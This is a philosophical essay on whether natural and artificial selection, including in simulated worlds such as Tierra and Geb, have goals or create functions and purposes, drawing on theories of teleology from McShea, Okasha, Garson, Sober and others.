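*Evolutionary trends and goal directedness* (McShea, 2023) argues that most large-scale evolutionary trends would count as goal-directed under McShea's "field theory". In this theory, a goal-directed thing moves or changes within a larger field that guides it. For example, the earth's magnetic field guides a sea turtle back to the beach where it hatched, even after a current has carried it off course. An "ecological field" similarly guides a lineage toward adaptation. Different lineages have repeatedly evolved flight and vision, and McShea treats this kind of convergence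 as large-scale plasticity and persistence. He does not claim that any mind or intention guides evolution, or that a trend must reach its goal.

But a marble in a bowl also passes this test. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the rim, and it rolls back if we push it away. Nagel did not want to call it goal-directed, because then the term would apply to nearly every process that settles into an equilibrium. He therefore also required the variables governing a goal-directed system to be independent of each other.

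Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, tries several ways of making this condition precise and finds that none of them works:

- If the system needs two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because temperature changes the length of the band.
- If it needs two independent forces that restore it to its goal, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies, because gravity and magnetism both pull it back.
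- If those forces must also be coordinated, the condition excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the water in the blood.
- If the system's own structure must produce the balance between disturbing and restoring forces, the marble qualifies again, because it stops returning once we shatter the bowl.

The beetles on their black rock are uncomfortably similar to the marble, because a fully dark population corresponds to the bottom of the bowl and differences in survival move the population there. McShea rejects Nagel's extra condition, since an engine's speed governor obeys natural laws like everything else. His criticism is fair, but it leaves him with fewer ways to exclude the marble, because gravity surrounds the marble wherever it rolls, much as the magnetic field surrounds the turtle. We could accept that marbles and lineages both have goals in a very thin sense,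 but builders who promise to leave goals out of a system are not promising that nothing in it will ever settle into a stable state.

### Representing the goal

Okasha thinks that behaviour alone cannot identify goals. The same behaviour can fit many goals, and some goals cannot be reached. A salmon may be swimming toward its home stream even if the stream has dried up. He therefore prefers something closer to Mayr's view, in which goal-directed behaviour arises partly from an inner state that represents the goal. The representation need not be conscious. A system might compare its current state with a stored representation of the goal and act to reduce the difference. Okasha is not sure that this covers every case. A tadpole's development into a frog would count only if something in its genome represents the adult frog, which is controversial.

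This test excludes the marble, because nothing in the marble or the bowl represents the bottom. It also seems to exclude natural selection. The best candidate for a representation is the genome, but even if a tadpole's genome represents a frog, it is the tadpole's development that uses it. Nothing in natural selection compares the present population of frogs with a representation of a future one.

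Selection by a score can pass this test. The user's final bounds are a stored description of the desired circuits, and the filter program keeps moving the population toward it. This is close to Okasha's example of how a system can produce goal-directed behaviour. Many fitness functions have no final target and only rank some individuals above others, but they still contain a description of what to look for. By this test, builders who delete a fitness function change more than vocabulary, because they remove something that could count as a goal of the selection process.

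By the same test, Zare's proposed system is closer to the soup than to the filter. RECLAIM would compare each network's energy with zero, but it would contain no description of an intelligent network, so if intelligence is a goal here, it is Zare's rather than the system's. The zero is also a stored value, but it marks the point at which a network ceases to exist, and the process does not use it to move the population toward anything.

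Okasha also considers the possibility that goals do not really exist in nature. Psychological studies suggest that people tend from an early age to see intentions and purposes where there are none. A firefly's mating display, a tadpole's metamorphosis and an immune system's production of T cells may have nothing in common except that all three remind us of someone pursuing an aim. If so, we project goals onto nature, though doing so may still help us understand it.

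People talk about evolution as if it had preferences. *Are humans misaligned with evolution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses how well human behaviour matches "evolution's utility function". On the projection view, we should ask whether talking like this is useful.

Okasha argues that treating an organism as an agent is useful when its traits all contribute to one overall end, a condition he calls unity of purpose. He applies this standard to organisms, but we can also apply it to selection. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a variant of the X chromosome that destroys sperm carrying a Y chromosome. These males produce far fewer viable sperm, but the variant spreads because it ends up in those that remain. Selection also favours mating behaviour that helps the same males reproduce. In another of Okasha's examples, a parasitic fluke makes an ant climb to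 the top of a blade of grass each evening, where a sheep may eat it. Selection among flukes favours getting the ant eaten, while selection among ants favours staying alive.

If selection were an agent, it would be working against itself in both cases. We could remove the conflict by saying that it wants whatever spreads to spread, but then it could never fail, and we would learn nothing from saying that it had succeeded.

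### Does selection maximize anything?

Talk of a utility function suggests that selection maximizes some quantity, and the obvious candidate is fitness. In the simplest mathematical model, this is correct. Fruit of Preterition, a blog that uses natural selection to think about agency and AI, presents the model for a population with several types whose fitnesses never change. If *p*ᵢ is the share of type *i* in the population, *w*ᵢ is its fitness (the factor by which its numbers grow in one generation), and *w̄* is the average fitness of the population, then the share in the next generation is

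*p*ᵢ′ = *p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ / *w̄*

This is the replicator equation. A type's share grows if its fitness is above the average and shrinks if it is below. To find the new average fitness, we multiply each new share by that type's fitness and add up the results, which gives the average of *w*² divided by *w̄*. Subtracting the old average gives

*w̄*′ − *w̄* = Var(*w*) / *w̄*

where Var(*w*) is the variance, a measure of how much fitness differs within the population. Suppose that two types each make up 50% of the population and have fitnesses of 1.0 and 1.2. The average is 1.100 and the variance is 0.01, so the average rises by 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009, to about 1.109. The fitter type now makes up about 54.5% of the population, and it will pass 99% after 26 generations. Since a variance can't be negative, the average never falls. It keeps rising toward 1.2, which it would reach if only the fitter type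 were left.

The result depends on the fitnesses staying fixed. In worlds like Geb and Tierra they don't, because how well a creature does depends on which others are around. The game of rock-paper-scissors is a simple model of this. Suppose that each member of a population always plays the same move against opponents drawn at random, gaining 1 for a win and losing 1 for a loss, and that its average payoff determines how fast its type grows. In continuous time, the replicator equation becomes

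d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)

where *x*ᵢ is a type's share, *f*ᵢ is its average payoff, and *f̄* is the average payoff in the whole population. If the shares of rock, paper and scissors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the payoffs are:

- rock: 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1
- paper: 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3
- scissors: 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2

The population's average fitness is 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × (−0.2) = 0. It is zero whatever the shares are, because one player's win is always another's loss. Selection is changing the population, with paper growing at a rate of 30% per unit of time, but average fitness isn't rising.

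Selection isn't maximizing any other quantity that depends only on the shares, because the population moves in a cycle. The product of the three shares is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, here −0.1 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0. These rates add up to zero for any shares, so the product stays at 0.03. No type can die out, since the product would then be 0, and the three shares can never become equal, since it would then be about 0.037. Instead, paper becomes common, then scissors, then rock, and eventually the shares return to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A quantity that rose throughout the cycle would be higher at the end than at the start, but one that depends only on the shares must have the same value at both points.

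(With separate generations the picture changes slightly. If each type's fitness is 1 plus its payoff, the shares after one generation are 0.45, 0.39 and 0.16, and their product has dropped to about 0.028. It goes on dropping as the swings get wider. We could say that selection is minimizing the product, but nobody would take that for its purpose.)

The continuous version also fails Nagel's test. If we add more scissors to the population, it generally moves to a different cycle and stays there. So selection behaves like a goal-directed system on the black rock but not in this game, although only the payoffs differ. This makes it hard to attribute a goal to selection in general.

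Selection, then, need not maximize anything. Even where it does, that isn't enough to give it a goal, since a marble reliably minimizes its height without having a goal. *Fruit of Preterition's Selection As Noisy Channel* calls natural selection "an optimizing process", which is a reasonable description of the first model but doesn't imply a purpose. Moving in cycles doesn't prove that a goal is absent either, since a night watchman has a good reason to return to the same door every hour.

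### Is survival the built-in goal?

Even without a quantity that always rises, one could say that selection has an obvious goal, which is survival and reproduction. Biologists themselves sometimes write this way about organisms. Okasha quotes Derek Roff's statement in 1992 that "the primary goal of any organism is to reproduce". If that goal comes with selection, nobody can build an evolving system without it. The argument goes roughly as follows:

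1. If a process consistently keeps things that do X and removes things that don't, X is its goal.
2. Selection consistently keeps things that survive and reproduce, and removes things that don't.
3. So survival and reproduction are the goal of selection.
4. Individuals that evolve through selection acquire its goal.
5. So anyone who sets up selection installs this goal, both in the process and in the individuals.

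The first premise is false. A crack in a rock face lets small stones through and holds back large ones, but it doesn't have the goal of collecting large stones. If someone builds a sieve to do the same job, the goal is that person's. Accepting the premise is the same mistake as inferring an aim from the fact that we can give every survivor a score of 1.

Much of the second premise is true by definition rather than a discovery about selection, because to be removed is to fail to survive. In *The Autonomy of Biology*, Mayr makes much the same point as Wallace, that natural selection is strictly speaking "a process of elimination", though Mayr makes an exception for sexual selection.

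The part about reproduction isn't true by definition, but it may not hold everywhere. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) argues that reproduction is only one way for selection to accumulate changes, and that long-lived clonal organisms and whole branches of the tree of life can adapt without it. *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution* (Thomas, 2026) points to tumours and microbial communities, which persist although they do not clearly reproduce as wholes. If they are right, the supposed goal shrinks from surviving and reproducing to persisting, which inanimate objects such as boulders also do.

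The fourth premise rests on a confusion between why a behaviour spread and what the individual is after. Okasha discusses plankton that move up and down in the water during the day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued that their goal is to keep the light around them at a constant level, because they respond in the same way to artificial light. But constant light doesn't itself help them survive. The advantage probably comes from something that goes along with it in nature, such as avoiding predators. If plankton have a goal at all, it is constant light, and they would presumably pursue it under a lamp even if doing so didn't help them survive.

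*Portia* spiders are a more impressive case. They hunt by making long detours around obstacles, losing sight of their prey on the way, and they seem to study the route before setting off. Experiments indicate that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision rather than planning the route. The rule spread because spiders that followed it caught prey and left offspring. The spider only needs to follow the rule; it doesn't need a plan for reaching its prey or a goal of leaving offspring. Organisms carry out the behaviours that helped their ancestors reproduce, and they can do this without pursuing reproduction.

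Biologists can still explain a good deal by treating organisms as if they wanted to maximize their fitness. Okasha defends this practice because most of an organism's traits contribute to that one end. He also warns that "goal" then refers to why a behaviour evolved, not to what causes it now. A worker honeybee eats eggs laid by other workers as if it wanted the queen's offspring to be reared instead, but in his view the bee has no such desire.

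Some evolved individuals, including most people, want to survive, but that is a fact about their minds and does not follow from their having evolved. So the argument does not show that every builder of an evolving system installs a goal. It does let builders predict that creatures that have evolved for a long time will mostly behave in ways that kept their ancestors' lineages going, whether or not they have any goals.

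### Noisy selection and foresight

A popular argument against selection having a goal is that it is too short-sighted. It favours whatever works now and can't accept a loss today for a gain later, whereas an agent with a goal often can. In 2026, *Fruit of Preterition* argued that this is wrong, or at least incomplete, because randomness in who survives can make selection "effectively non-myopic".

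The argument starts from the limits of selection. An individual with a slight advantage may die by accident, and one with a slight disadvantage may be lucky. In a large population this luck averages out, but in a small one it can hide small differences in fitness. If *s* is the difference and *N*ₑ is the effective size of the population, selection reliably acts on the difference only if

|*s*| × *N*ₑ ≥ 1

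In a population of 1,000, for example, selection can act on a difference of 1%, but chance outweighs a difference of 0.01%. Geb's grid holds at most 400 creatures, so by this rule selection there can't reliably act on differences smaller than about 0.25%.

Now suppose that a mutation costs each carrier 0.1% of its fitness but spares its lineage a 1% penalty that comes from adapting too slowly when conditions change. In a population of 500, the cost is lost in the noise but the benefit isn't, so the mutation can last long enough for the benefit to count. In a population of 10,000, selection can remove the mutation because of its immediate cost. More generally, if δ*w* is the penalty avoided and *s* is the cost, a mutation of this kind can succeed when

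1/δ*w* ≤ *N*ₑ ≤ 1/*s*

which in this example means a population between 100 and 1,000. The blogger describes the derivation as very heuristic and expects a proper treatment to be more complicated.

A second model concerns a tribe that can live in one of two places. In the Gardens it multiplies tenfold in 99% of generations, but in the other 1% a disaster wipes it out. On the Heath it always multiplies by 1.1. The Gardens are much better on average, with an expected growth factor of 9.9. But growth factors multiply over time, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. A tribe in the Gardens has about a 37% chance of lasting 100 generations and less than a 1% chance of lasting 500. For a while the Gardens will hold most of the people, but in the long run only Heath tribes will be left. (The disaster has to strike the whole tribe at once. If it killed 1% of the members separately in each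 generation, the tribe would hardly notice.)

Selection can then affect the structure of the genome, which influences what mutations do and how often they occur. For a Heath lineage, a mutation that makes its members prefer the Gardens is as bad in the long run as one that kills them immediately. Lineages whose genomes make this mutation less likely will outlast the others, even if the protection has some disadvantages. The blogger extends the idea to metabolism. Organisms depend on a few core chemical cycles that fail badly when a mutation alters them. The blogger sees about a 30% chance that this fragility evolved because it makes harmful mutants fail at once, so selection doesn't take many generations to remove them.

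It is unclear how common such effects are. The blogger claims only that they can exist in principle, and says that dramatic cases which harm individuals seem uncommon in biology. The best-established example is bet-hedging, in which organisms vary their behaviour instead of always doing what is most likely to succeed, so that one bad season doesn't destroy the whole lineage. Still, the argument is enough to show that builders shouldn't rely on short-sightedness to prove that selection has no goal. A simulated world with a small population and rare disasters could evolve resource-intensive precautions that look planned.

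It doesn't follow that selection has foresight. Heath tribes predominate because the tribes in the Gardens have already died. The process reflects a longer stretch of the past than we might have expected, but it contains information about the future only in so far as the future resembles the past. Mayr (1983), in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?*, insisted that adaptation is strictly "a posteriori", so a trait's future usefulness has no bearing on whether it is an adaptation. The mechanism also differs from an agent's planning. A person usually plans further ahead by noticing more, whereas selection in the mutation model can favour the long-term benefit only because it is insensitive to a small immediate disadvantage.

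We could distinguish foresight from selection by ending the disasters. If the Heath-dwellers had foresight and learned that the Gardens would be safe from now on, they could move immediately. Under selection alone, they would stay on the Heath, still burdened by their protection against a mutation that had become harmless, until some happened to move and left more descendants than the rest.

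## Whether selection creates functions, and whether functions are purposes

The tribes on the Heath could go on carrying their protection against the Gardens mutation long after the disasters had ended. A biologist who found it there would want to know what it was for, and "keeping the tribe out of the Gardens" would be a sensible answer. That answer does not credit selection with foresight or a goal, because it is about a part of the organisms that evolved. But it suggests that builders who let survival do all the selecting will still end up with a world full of things that are for something. We can set out the argument as follows:

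1. The function of a part is the effect for which past selection favoured it.
2. Selection by survival favours parts for some of their effects and not for others.
3. So parts that evolve through selection by survival have functions.
4. Functions are purposes.
5. So selection by survival creates purposes.

Philosophers disagree about what a function is, and the argument works only if "function" means the same in step 1 as in step 4.

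### The heart and its noise

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Doctors can use the noise to diagnose illnesses, but few people would say that hearts are for thumping. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a definition that explains the difference. In the version Tugby quotes in *Teleology*, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Pumping and thumping are both consequences of having a heart, but we have hearts only because they pump.

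Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, who developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s, appealed to natural selection to avoid implying that a heart's pumping caused that same heart to exist. Your heart exists because earlier hearts pumped. *Function, persistence, and selection* (Bourrat 2021) quotes Neander's version, in which a part's function is whatever earlier parts of the same type did that contributed to the ancestors' inclusive fitness, and so caused selection to favour the genes for that part. Inclusive fitness also counts the offspring of relatives, so a worker bee's stinger can have the function of defending the hive, even though it does not usually help the worker to have offspring of her own.

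This selected-effect theory is attractive mainly because it explains so much. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, lists three things a theory of function should do. It should separate functions from lucky accidents, since noses are for breathing although they also hold up glasses. It should show how naming a trait's function can explain why the trait exists. On the leading theory, zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies, and striped zebras left more offspring than plain ones. Finally, it should allow for malfunction. A broken arm still has its function even though it can't perform it, because that function depends on the arm's history rather than its present abilities.

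One objection is that William Harvey knew in 1616 that the heart's function is to pump blood, more than two centuries before the theory of natural selection. Millikan replied that the theory of functions is meant to explain what functions are, not what people have in mind when they talk about them. Similarly, people could recognize water before chemists discovered that it is H₂O.

Defenders of the theory also have to decide how much of a trait's history counts toward its function. Feathers may have spread first because they attracted mates, then because they kept animals warm, and later because they made flight possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths independently proposed that only recent selection counts. On their view, the protection on the Heath keeps its function for a while after the last disaster and then loses it, though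 it is hard to say exactly when.

The theory is simplest when a trait spreads until nearly every member of the population has it. In 2022, Christie and colleagues argued that it works much less well when a trait's value depends on how common the trait is, as it usually does in worlds like Geb and Tierra. Okasha replied that the problem may be less severe if such populations usually settle into a stable equilibrium. That reply doesn't cover rock-paper-scissors, where the shares of the three strategies can cycle forever. Garson's reply covers this case too, because it says past selection only has to help explain why a trait is present at all. Among ruffs, a species of wading bird, about 1% of males look like females, and their unusual features have functions even though selection keeps them rare. Playing paper could likewise have the function of beating rock, since paper would probably have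 died out if it didn't beat rock.

### Selection of and selection for

Step 2 requires selection to favour the heart's pumping and not its noise, although every animal with one has the other. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, explains this by distinguishing selection *of* from selection *for*. If animals with hearts leave more offspring than animals without them, there is selection *of* animals whose hearts pump and also of animals whose hearts thump, because they are the same animals. There is selection *for* a trait only if having it causes organisms to reproduce more successfully, which is true of pumping but not of thumping.

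Sober (2008) discusses a simpler example, a toy that sorts a batch of marbles in which the round ones are also the red ones. The toy selects for roundness, not redness, because colour makes no difference to how it sorts.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor denied that natural selection could make this distinction. Suppose that all the small black things in the air around a pond are flies, and all the flies are small black things. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small black things will catch the same meals and leave the same number of offspring. To say that selection favoured one behaviour and not the other, we have to say what would have happened around a pond where most of the small black things were pellets. In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor doubts that natural selection can settle this, because it has nothing in mind, unlike a grandmother who breeds zinnias for market. The zinnias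 that fetch the best prices also have the most elaborate roots, but she has price in mind, so she is selecting for price and would pick zinnias with short roots if those sold better.

Fodor later developed the argument with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini in their book *What Darwin Got Wrong*. They accepted that laws about which traits selection favours could take the place of a mind, but they thought there were no such laws, because whether a trait helps an organism depends so heavily on circumstances. If they were right, step 2 would be false for any two traits that always occur together, and nothing would make it true that hearts evolved for pumping.

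Sober replies that "selection for" is an ordinary causal notion. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini agreed that we can find out whether the whisky or the ice makes people drunk by serving them separately. We could test hearts the same way, by stopping the pumping but not the thumping, or the reverse. When two genes always occur together, geneticists can knock out one, then the other, and then both. The geneticists have minds, but they are only finding out what affects survival, and it would do so even if nobody were looking.

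Sober also thinks that there are laws of the kind Fodor wanted. The force of gravity on the earth depends on the mass of everything else, but that doesn't mean gravity has no laws. In biology, Ronald Fisher's model of sex ratios applies to populations that mate at random and in which sons take as many resources to raise as daughters. If there are more males than females in such a population, there will be selection for producing daughters. Sober concedes that this model is true by mathematics alone, so people who think that laws must be empirical won't call it a law. But we can use it to work out what would happen in other circumstances, which is what Fodor's argument requires.

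Fodor conceded that there is a fact about what the marble toy selects for, but objected that this gives us no general theory of selection, because every sorting mechanism works in its own way. But step 2 requires only that there is a fact in each case about what is selected for.

The builder of an artificial world can find out what a trait was selected for more easily than a biologist can. In Tierra, for example, a shorter program copies itself in fewer steps and takes up less memory. To find out which of these matters, the builder could restart the world from a saved copy and give each program running time in proportion to its length, so that short programs no longer copied themselves faster. If programs then stopped getting shorter, the original selection was probably for speed.

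Having a mind in charge does not settle the matter either, despite Fodor's grandmother example. Suppose the user of the filter program wants circuits that block all high frequencies, but the program tests how well they block only ten. Selection will favour circuits for blocking those ten, whatever the user wants. The grandmother's intentions matter because she does the sorting herself, whereas here the program does it.

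Fodor's example leaves open what the frog is trying to catch. An experiment with pellets could show that selection favoured snapping because it brought in food, and that the food's colour made no difference. We would then know what the frog's tongue is for, but not whether the frog wants flies, food or black dots, or wants anything at all.

### Functions without selection

Robert Cummins rejected step 1 in 1975. He thought that when we name a part's function, we explain how it contributes to something the whole system can do, and that how the part came to be there is a separate question. For example, the function of the contractile vacuole, a small sac in protozoa, is to remove excess water because that is what it contributes to the organism.

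Sometimes this is the only kind of function we can discover. Ron Amundson and George Lauder pointed out that palaeontologists usually cannot learn how selection acted on extinct animals, but can work out what a fossil bone was able to do. Geb's makers had nearly the opposite problem, since they could watch selection happen but couldn't say what the parts of the evolved networks contributed.

Something needs very little to have a function in Cummins's sense. For example, he admitted that the heart's beating keeps the circulatory system from being completely quiet. His answer was that functions depend on which ability we are trying to explain. The heart functions as a pump if we want to know how blood carries oxygen around the body. But if functions depend on our interests, it's hard to see how they could be the system's own purposes. Cummins also accepted that nothing can malfunction in his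 sense, so a heart with a hole in it lacks the function of circulating enough blood. The parts of an evolved program have functions of this kind, and so do rocks in a river, if we are interested in how the river widens its delta.

Tugby tries to exclude the rocks by adding that a function must contribute to one of the system's goals. On this account, a trait can also have a function that selection never favoured. Sea turtles' flippers probably didn't evolve for digging, but digging counts as one of their functions because turtles reproduce by burying their eggs in holes they dig. Christopher Boorse, whose account Tugby mostly follows, even accepted that holding up glasses would become a normal function of the nose if enough people wore them.

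If functions depend on goals, selection alone does not create functions, since the organism must also have a goal. Tugby writes that biologists largely agree that this goal is survival, and perhaps reproduction. But the plankton can follow the light, and the *Portia* spiders can follow horizontal lines, without pursuing either. If "goal" here only means what a behaviour evolved for, Tugby's account depends on selected effects after all. Tugby suggests instead that some things in nature have powers directed toward ends, and that we cannot explain this directedness in other terms. If so, purposes may already be present in whatever the builder makes the world from, and leaving out the fitness function would not remove them.

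Nguyen, in *A Functional Naturalism*, argues against step 1 with a cell that has no ancestors. Synthetic biologists are trying to build simple living cells from non-living molecules, and Nguyen calls the first one to succeed Eve. Some part of Eve will take in material and use it for growth and repair. Without this part Eve would die, so Nguyen concludes that metabolism is its function, although selection had nothing to do with it. To answer the objection that the part gets its function from the scientists' intentions, Nguyen imagines a scientist who has hit her head and now believes that the part stores information. She builds an exact duplicate of Eve, and the part keeps the duplicate alive even though she meant it to do something else.

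Tom Ray wrote Tierra's first program by hand, so its copying routine had no history of selection. A defender of the selected-effect theory could say that the routine had only the purpose Ray gave it, and that it gained a function of its own once good copiers had displaced bad ones. That is reasonable, but the routine did the same thing for the first program as for its descendants, so it is a little strange to think that a purpose appeared somewhere in between.

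None of this refutes the selected-effect theory as an account of one kind of function. Many philosophers, including Garson, accept that biologists use the word "function" in more than one way. But then step 4 has to be true of selected effects in particular, and we can't support it with examples that are plausible because they involve another kind of function.

### Rocks on a beach

Waves wear away the soft rocks on a beach and leave the hard ones. Resisting erosion seems to be the function of the rocks' hardness under Wright's definition, since the hardness is there because it resists erosion, and the resistance is a consequence of the hardness. Millikan and Neander can say that rocks have no functions because they don't reproduce.

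Garson considers this restriction arbitrary, because some parts of the brain seem to acquire functions without reproducing. If experimenters cover one of a kitten's eyes from birth, most of the neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. This doesn't happen if they cover both eyes, so active connections must be driving out inactive ones, rather than the inactive ones simply withering from lack of use. Garson concludes that the surviving connections have the function of carrying information from the open eye, because that is why they survived. More generally, he defines a function as an activity that caused a trait to reproduce more, or last longer, than the alternatives in a population.

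The theory now seems to give the rocks functions too. Garson first answered that the rocks are not a population, because how fast one erodes makes no difference to the others. Neander replied with a pile of rocks in which the hard ones grind down the soft ones as the waves come in. Garson answered that each rock in a pile affects only its neighbours, while the members of a population affect many others. Peter Schulte then proposed rocks that crash into each other on their way down a mountainside, and Brandon Conley proposed rocks in a rock tumbler. In the latest version of the theory, Garson requires the members of a population to affect each other by using common resources. Two mice that run for the same food pellet meet this condition, but rocks in a tumbler don't, because they don't use anything up.

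This excludes the rocks, but it also seems to exclude some clear cases of selection by survival. If Braitenberg's vehicles run on a table with plenty of room, a sensor that turns a vehicle away from the edge keeps it from falling off, and after many rounds of copying most of the vehicles will have one. It would be odd to deny that the sensor has the function of avoiding the edge just because the vehicles never get in each other's way. Bourrat raises a similar difficulty using an example from Lewontin, in which two strains of bacteria divide at different speeds with more food than they can use. Neither strain holds the other back, but Lewontin still regarded this as natural selection.

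Requiring reproduction again wouldn't solve the problem. Bedau argued that clay crystals could undergo natural selection in a world without life, and Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that duplicates any ball bearing that falls into a gap. Smooth ball bearings fall in more often, so they eventually greatly outnumber the rough ones. Most people don't think the crystals or the ball bearings acquire functions this way. This matters for evolving programs, because a string of 64 bytes that copies itself over its neighbours is arguably more like a crystal than a zebra.

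Bourrat accepts that the hardness of the rocks has the function of resisting erosion, but considers this function very uninteresting. The interesting functions belong to complex parts such as hearts, which selection can hardly produce unless individuals multiply. Suppose an organ requires three changes, each change happens to one individual in a thousand, and we start with a million individuals. If selection can only remove individuals, it eventually leaves the thousand that have the first change. About one of them gets the second change, and it has only about a one in a thousand chance of also getting the third. If individuals multiply, the thousand with the first change can refill the population to a million. About a thousand of those get the second change, and their descendants can refill the population again before the third. So survival without reproduction may be enough to create functions,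 but not to produce much of what builders hope to evolve.

Bourrat also suggests that functions come in degrees, which we could measure by how much selection has adapted a trait to its environment. A heart would then have a lot of function and a hard rock very little. This is a more plausible approach than looking for a definition of "population" that excludes every possible collection of rocks. But it makes step 4 harder to accept, because if functions are purposes, a hard rock would also have a small amount of purpose.

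### Systems that keep themselves in existence

Another difference between a rock and an animal is that a rock can last for a long time without doing anything, while an animal has to keep eating, breathing and repairing itself or it will stop existing. The organizational account of function, which Matteo Mossio, Alvaro Moreno and others have developed, starts from this difference. On this account, a part has a function if what it does helps maintain the complex organization of the system, and this organization helps keep the part in existence. For example, the heart pumps blood, the blood carries oxygen to the whole body, and some of that oxygen keeps the heart's own cells alive.

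The idea resembles one of Kant's. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, explains that Kant saw organisms as organizing themselves, so that each part is both a means and an end for the others. Unlike a knife, whose purpose is only derived, an organism seems to get its purposes from its own activity. On the organizational account, this requires no history of selection, so Eve would have functions from the moment it started to maintain itself.

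If the organizational account is correct, it is the most serious challenge to builders who select by viability. Mossio and colleagues, whom Tugby quotes, identify a system's goal states with "the stability points (or set of points) through which the system can exist". That is close to Ashby's and Aubin's idea of a set of states within which a system survives. Builders who select whatever stays within that set favour systems whose parts help them stay there, and on this account those parts have purposes. Zare defends RECLAIM's energy equation on the grounds that it measures whether a unit can sustain itself, but that would then be a reason to expect purposes in the system.

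However, a system needs more than a loop of causes to qualify. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it, but few people think the flame's heat has a purpose. Mossio and colleagues therefore also require the system to have different parts that contribute in different ways. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon sets a similar standard in his book *Incomplete Nature*. He imagines molecules that help produce each other and also produce pieces that assemble into a shell around them. The shell keeps the molecules together when the reaction stops, and if the shell breaks, the reaction can restart and build a new one. The reaction and the shell's assembly would each soon run down alone, but together they preserve the conditions both need. Deacon thinks purpose in nature began with something like this.

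Most simulated creatures do not maintain themselves in this sense. A PolyWorld creature that finds food keeps its energy up, so the program does not delete it. But eating doesn't build or repair its neural network, which would stay in memory even if the program never checked the creature's energy. The same would probably be true of RECLAIM's networks. Self-maintenance in these systems mostly means meeting a condition for not being deleted, although a simulation could require its creatures to rebuild their own parts.

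Self-copying programs come closer in one respect. Mutations and other programs keep destroying copies of a replicator in the soup, and the replicator lasts only because the remaining copies make new ones. But copying preserves the line of copies, and usually does nothing to preserve the string that does the copying. Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez have made a similar objection to the organizational account in biology. What parents pass on to their offspring does not maintain the parents, as is clear from salmon that die after spawning. To give reproduction a function, the account has to treat several generations as one self-maintaining system. It then explains the parts of today's salmon by what the same parts did in earlier salmon, which brings it back to Wright's definition.

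Nahas instead objects that the organizational account focuses on how a physical system could have purposes and leaves too little for purposes to explain. For Nahas, purposes come from agents, and an agent is an organism that pursues a way of life through many coordinated activities. Staying alive is only part of this. If Nahas is right, a program that only maintained itself might not have purposes even if it passed all of Mossio's tests.

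### What "for" adds to causal history

Step 4 remains. Saying that a heart is *supposed* to pump might be a judgment about how things ought to be, or only a description of how hearts came to exist. Garson takes the second view. He calls functions "teleological" because they can be used to explain why a trait exists, and "normative" because a trait can fail to perform them. Neither term, as he uses it, involves values. On this view, saying that stripes are for deterring flies means that stripes deterred flies in the past and that this is partly why zebras still have them.

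Some critics doubt that selected effects can provide even this much. Paul Davies argued that if we define hearts by their function, something that can't pump isn't a heart, so it can't be a malfunctioning heart. Ema Sullivan-Bissett answered that we can identify hearts partly by their structure. This seems right, and structure is even easier to use with programs, since we can compare a faulty copying routine with its ancestors byte by byte.

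Tierra's one-bit parasites can violate this kind of norm without being worse off. Suppose selection had favoured the original pattern because it led programs to their own copying routines. The parasite's altered pattern no longer does this, so it is malfunctioning by the historical standard. Yet the parasite may leave more copies than its parent did, and nobody has a reason to want the pattern repaired, except perhaps on behalf of the host.

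Garson accepts other, similar consequences. The brain's reward system evolved to make animals pursue things like food and sex, but through learning it can acquire the function of making them pursue cocaine instead. An antibody could acquire the function of attacking healthy tissue. Harriet Fagerberg considers such conflicts a problem for Garson's theory. They are less of a problem if a function only explains why something is there, because a part can be selected for one effect in evolution and for an opposite one during an individual's life.

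Nguyen takes the first view, that functional explanations are always partly about what is good. A metabolism has a function because the cell needs it to live, and in Bedau's lifeless world of crystals nothing has a function, however much selection occurs. This fits the way most people think about purposes. But on this view, showing that selection created a function also requires showing that things can go well or badly for whatever evolved, which is plausible for a zebra but doubtful for a string of bytes.

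The argument from selection to purpose therefore faces a difficulty on either view of function. If a function is only a selected effect, evolved programs have functions, but calling them purposes adds nothing to the history of how they evolved. If a function must also be good for something, it is closer to the usual meaning of purpose, but selection alone is not enough to create one. The organizational account might avoid this by deriving the good of a system from the fact that it maintains itself. Even then, it would apply only to systems that maintain themselves, and it is not obvious why existing should be good for a system merely because its parts keep it going.

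Builders can therefore accept that the parts of their creatures have selected-effect functions. This doesn't break the rule of non-agentic emergence, even on the strong reading, because a copying routine is neither a goal nor an agent. They should be more careful about claiming that nothing in their world is *for* anything. If hearts are for pumping because of how they evolved, then a copying routine that evolved the same way is for copying, and a builder who denies this has to explain what hearts have that the routine lacks.

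## Whether a process without goals produces beings with goals

A copying routine can have the function of copying without wanting to copy anything. Whole individuals are a harder case, because some of them do seem to want things. A swallow flying south looks as if it is trying to reach a warmer place. Selection by survival alone may produce artificial creatures that look just as determined, even if the selection has no goal of its own.

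### Process and product

Many of the biologists who denied that evolution follows a plan still said that organisms have goals. Okasha quotes the French biologist Jacques Monod, who thought that being "endowed with a project or purpose" was one of the most fundamental characteristics of living things. Mayr, who insisted that no program guides evolution, called goal-directed behaviour "extremely widespread in the organic world". These views are compatible because a process need not share the properties of what it produces, just as an oven can make bread crusty without being crusty itself.

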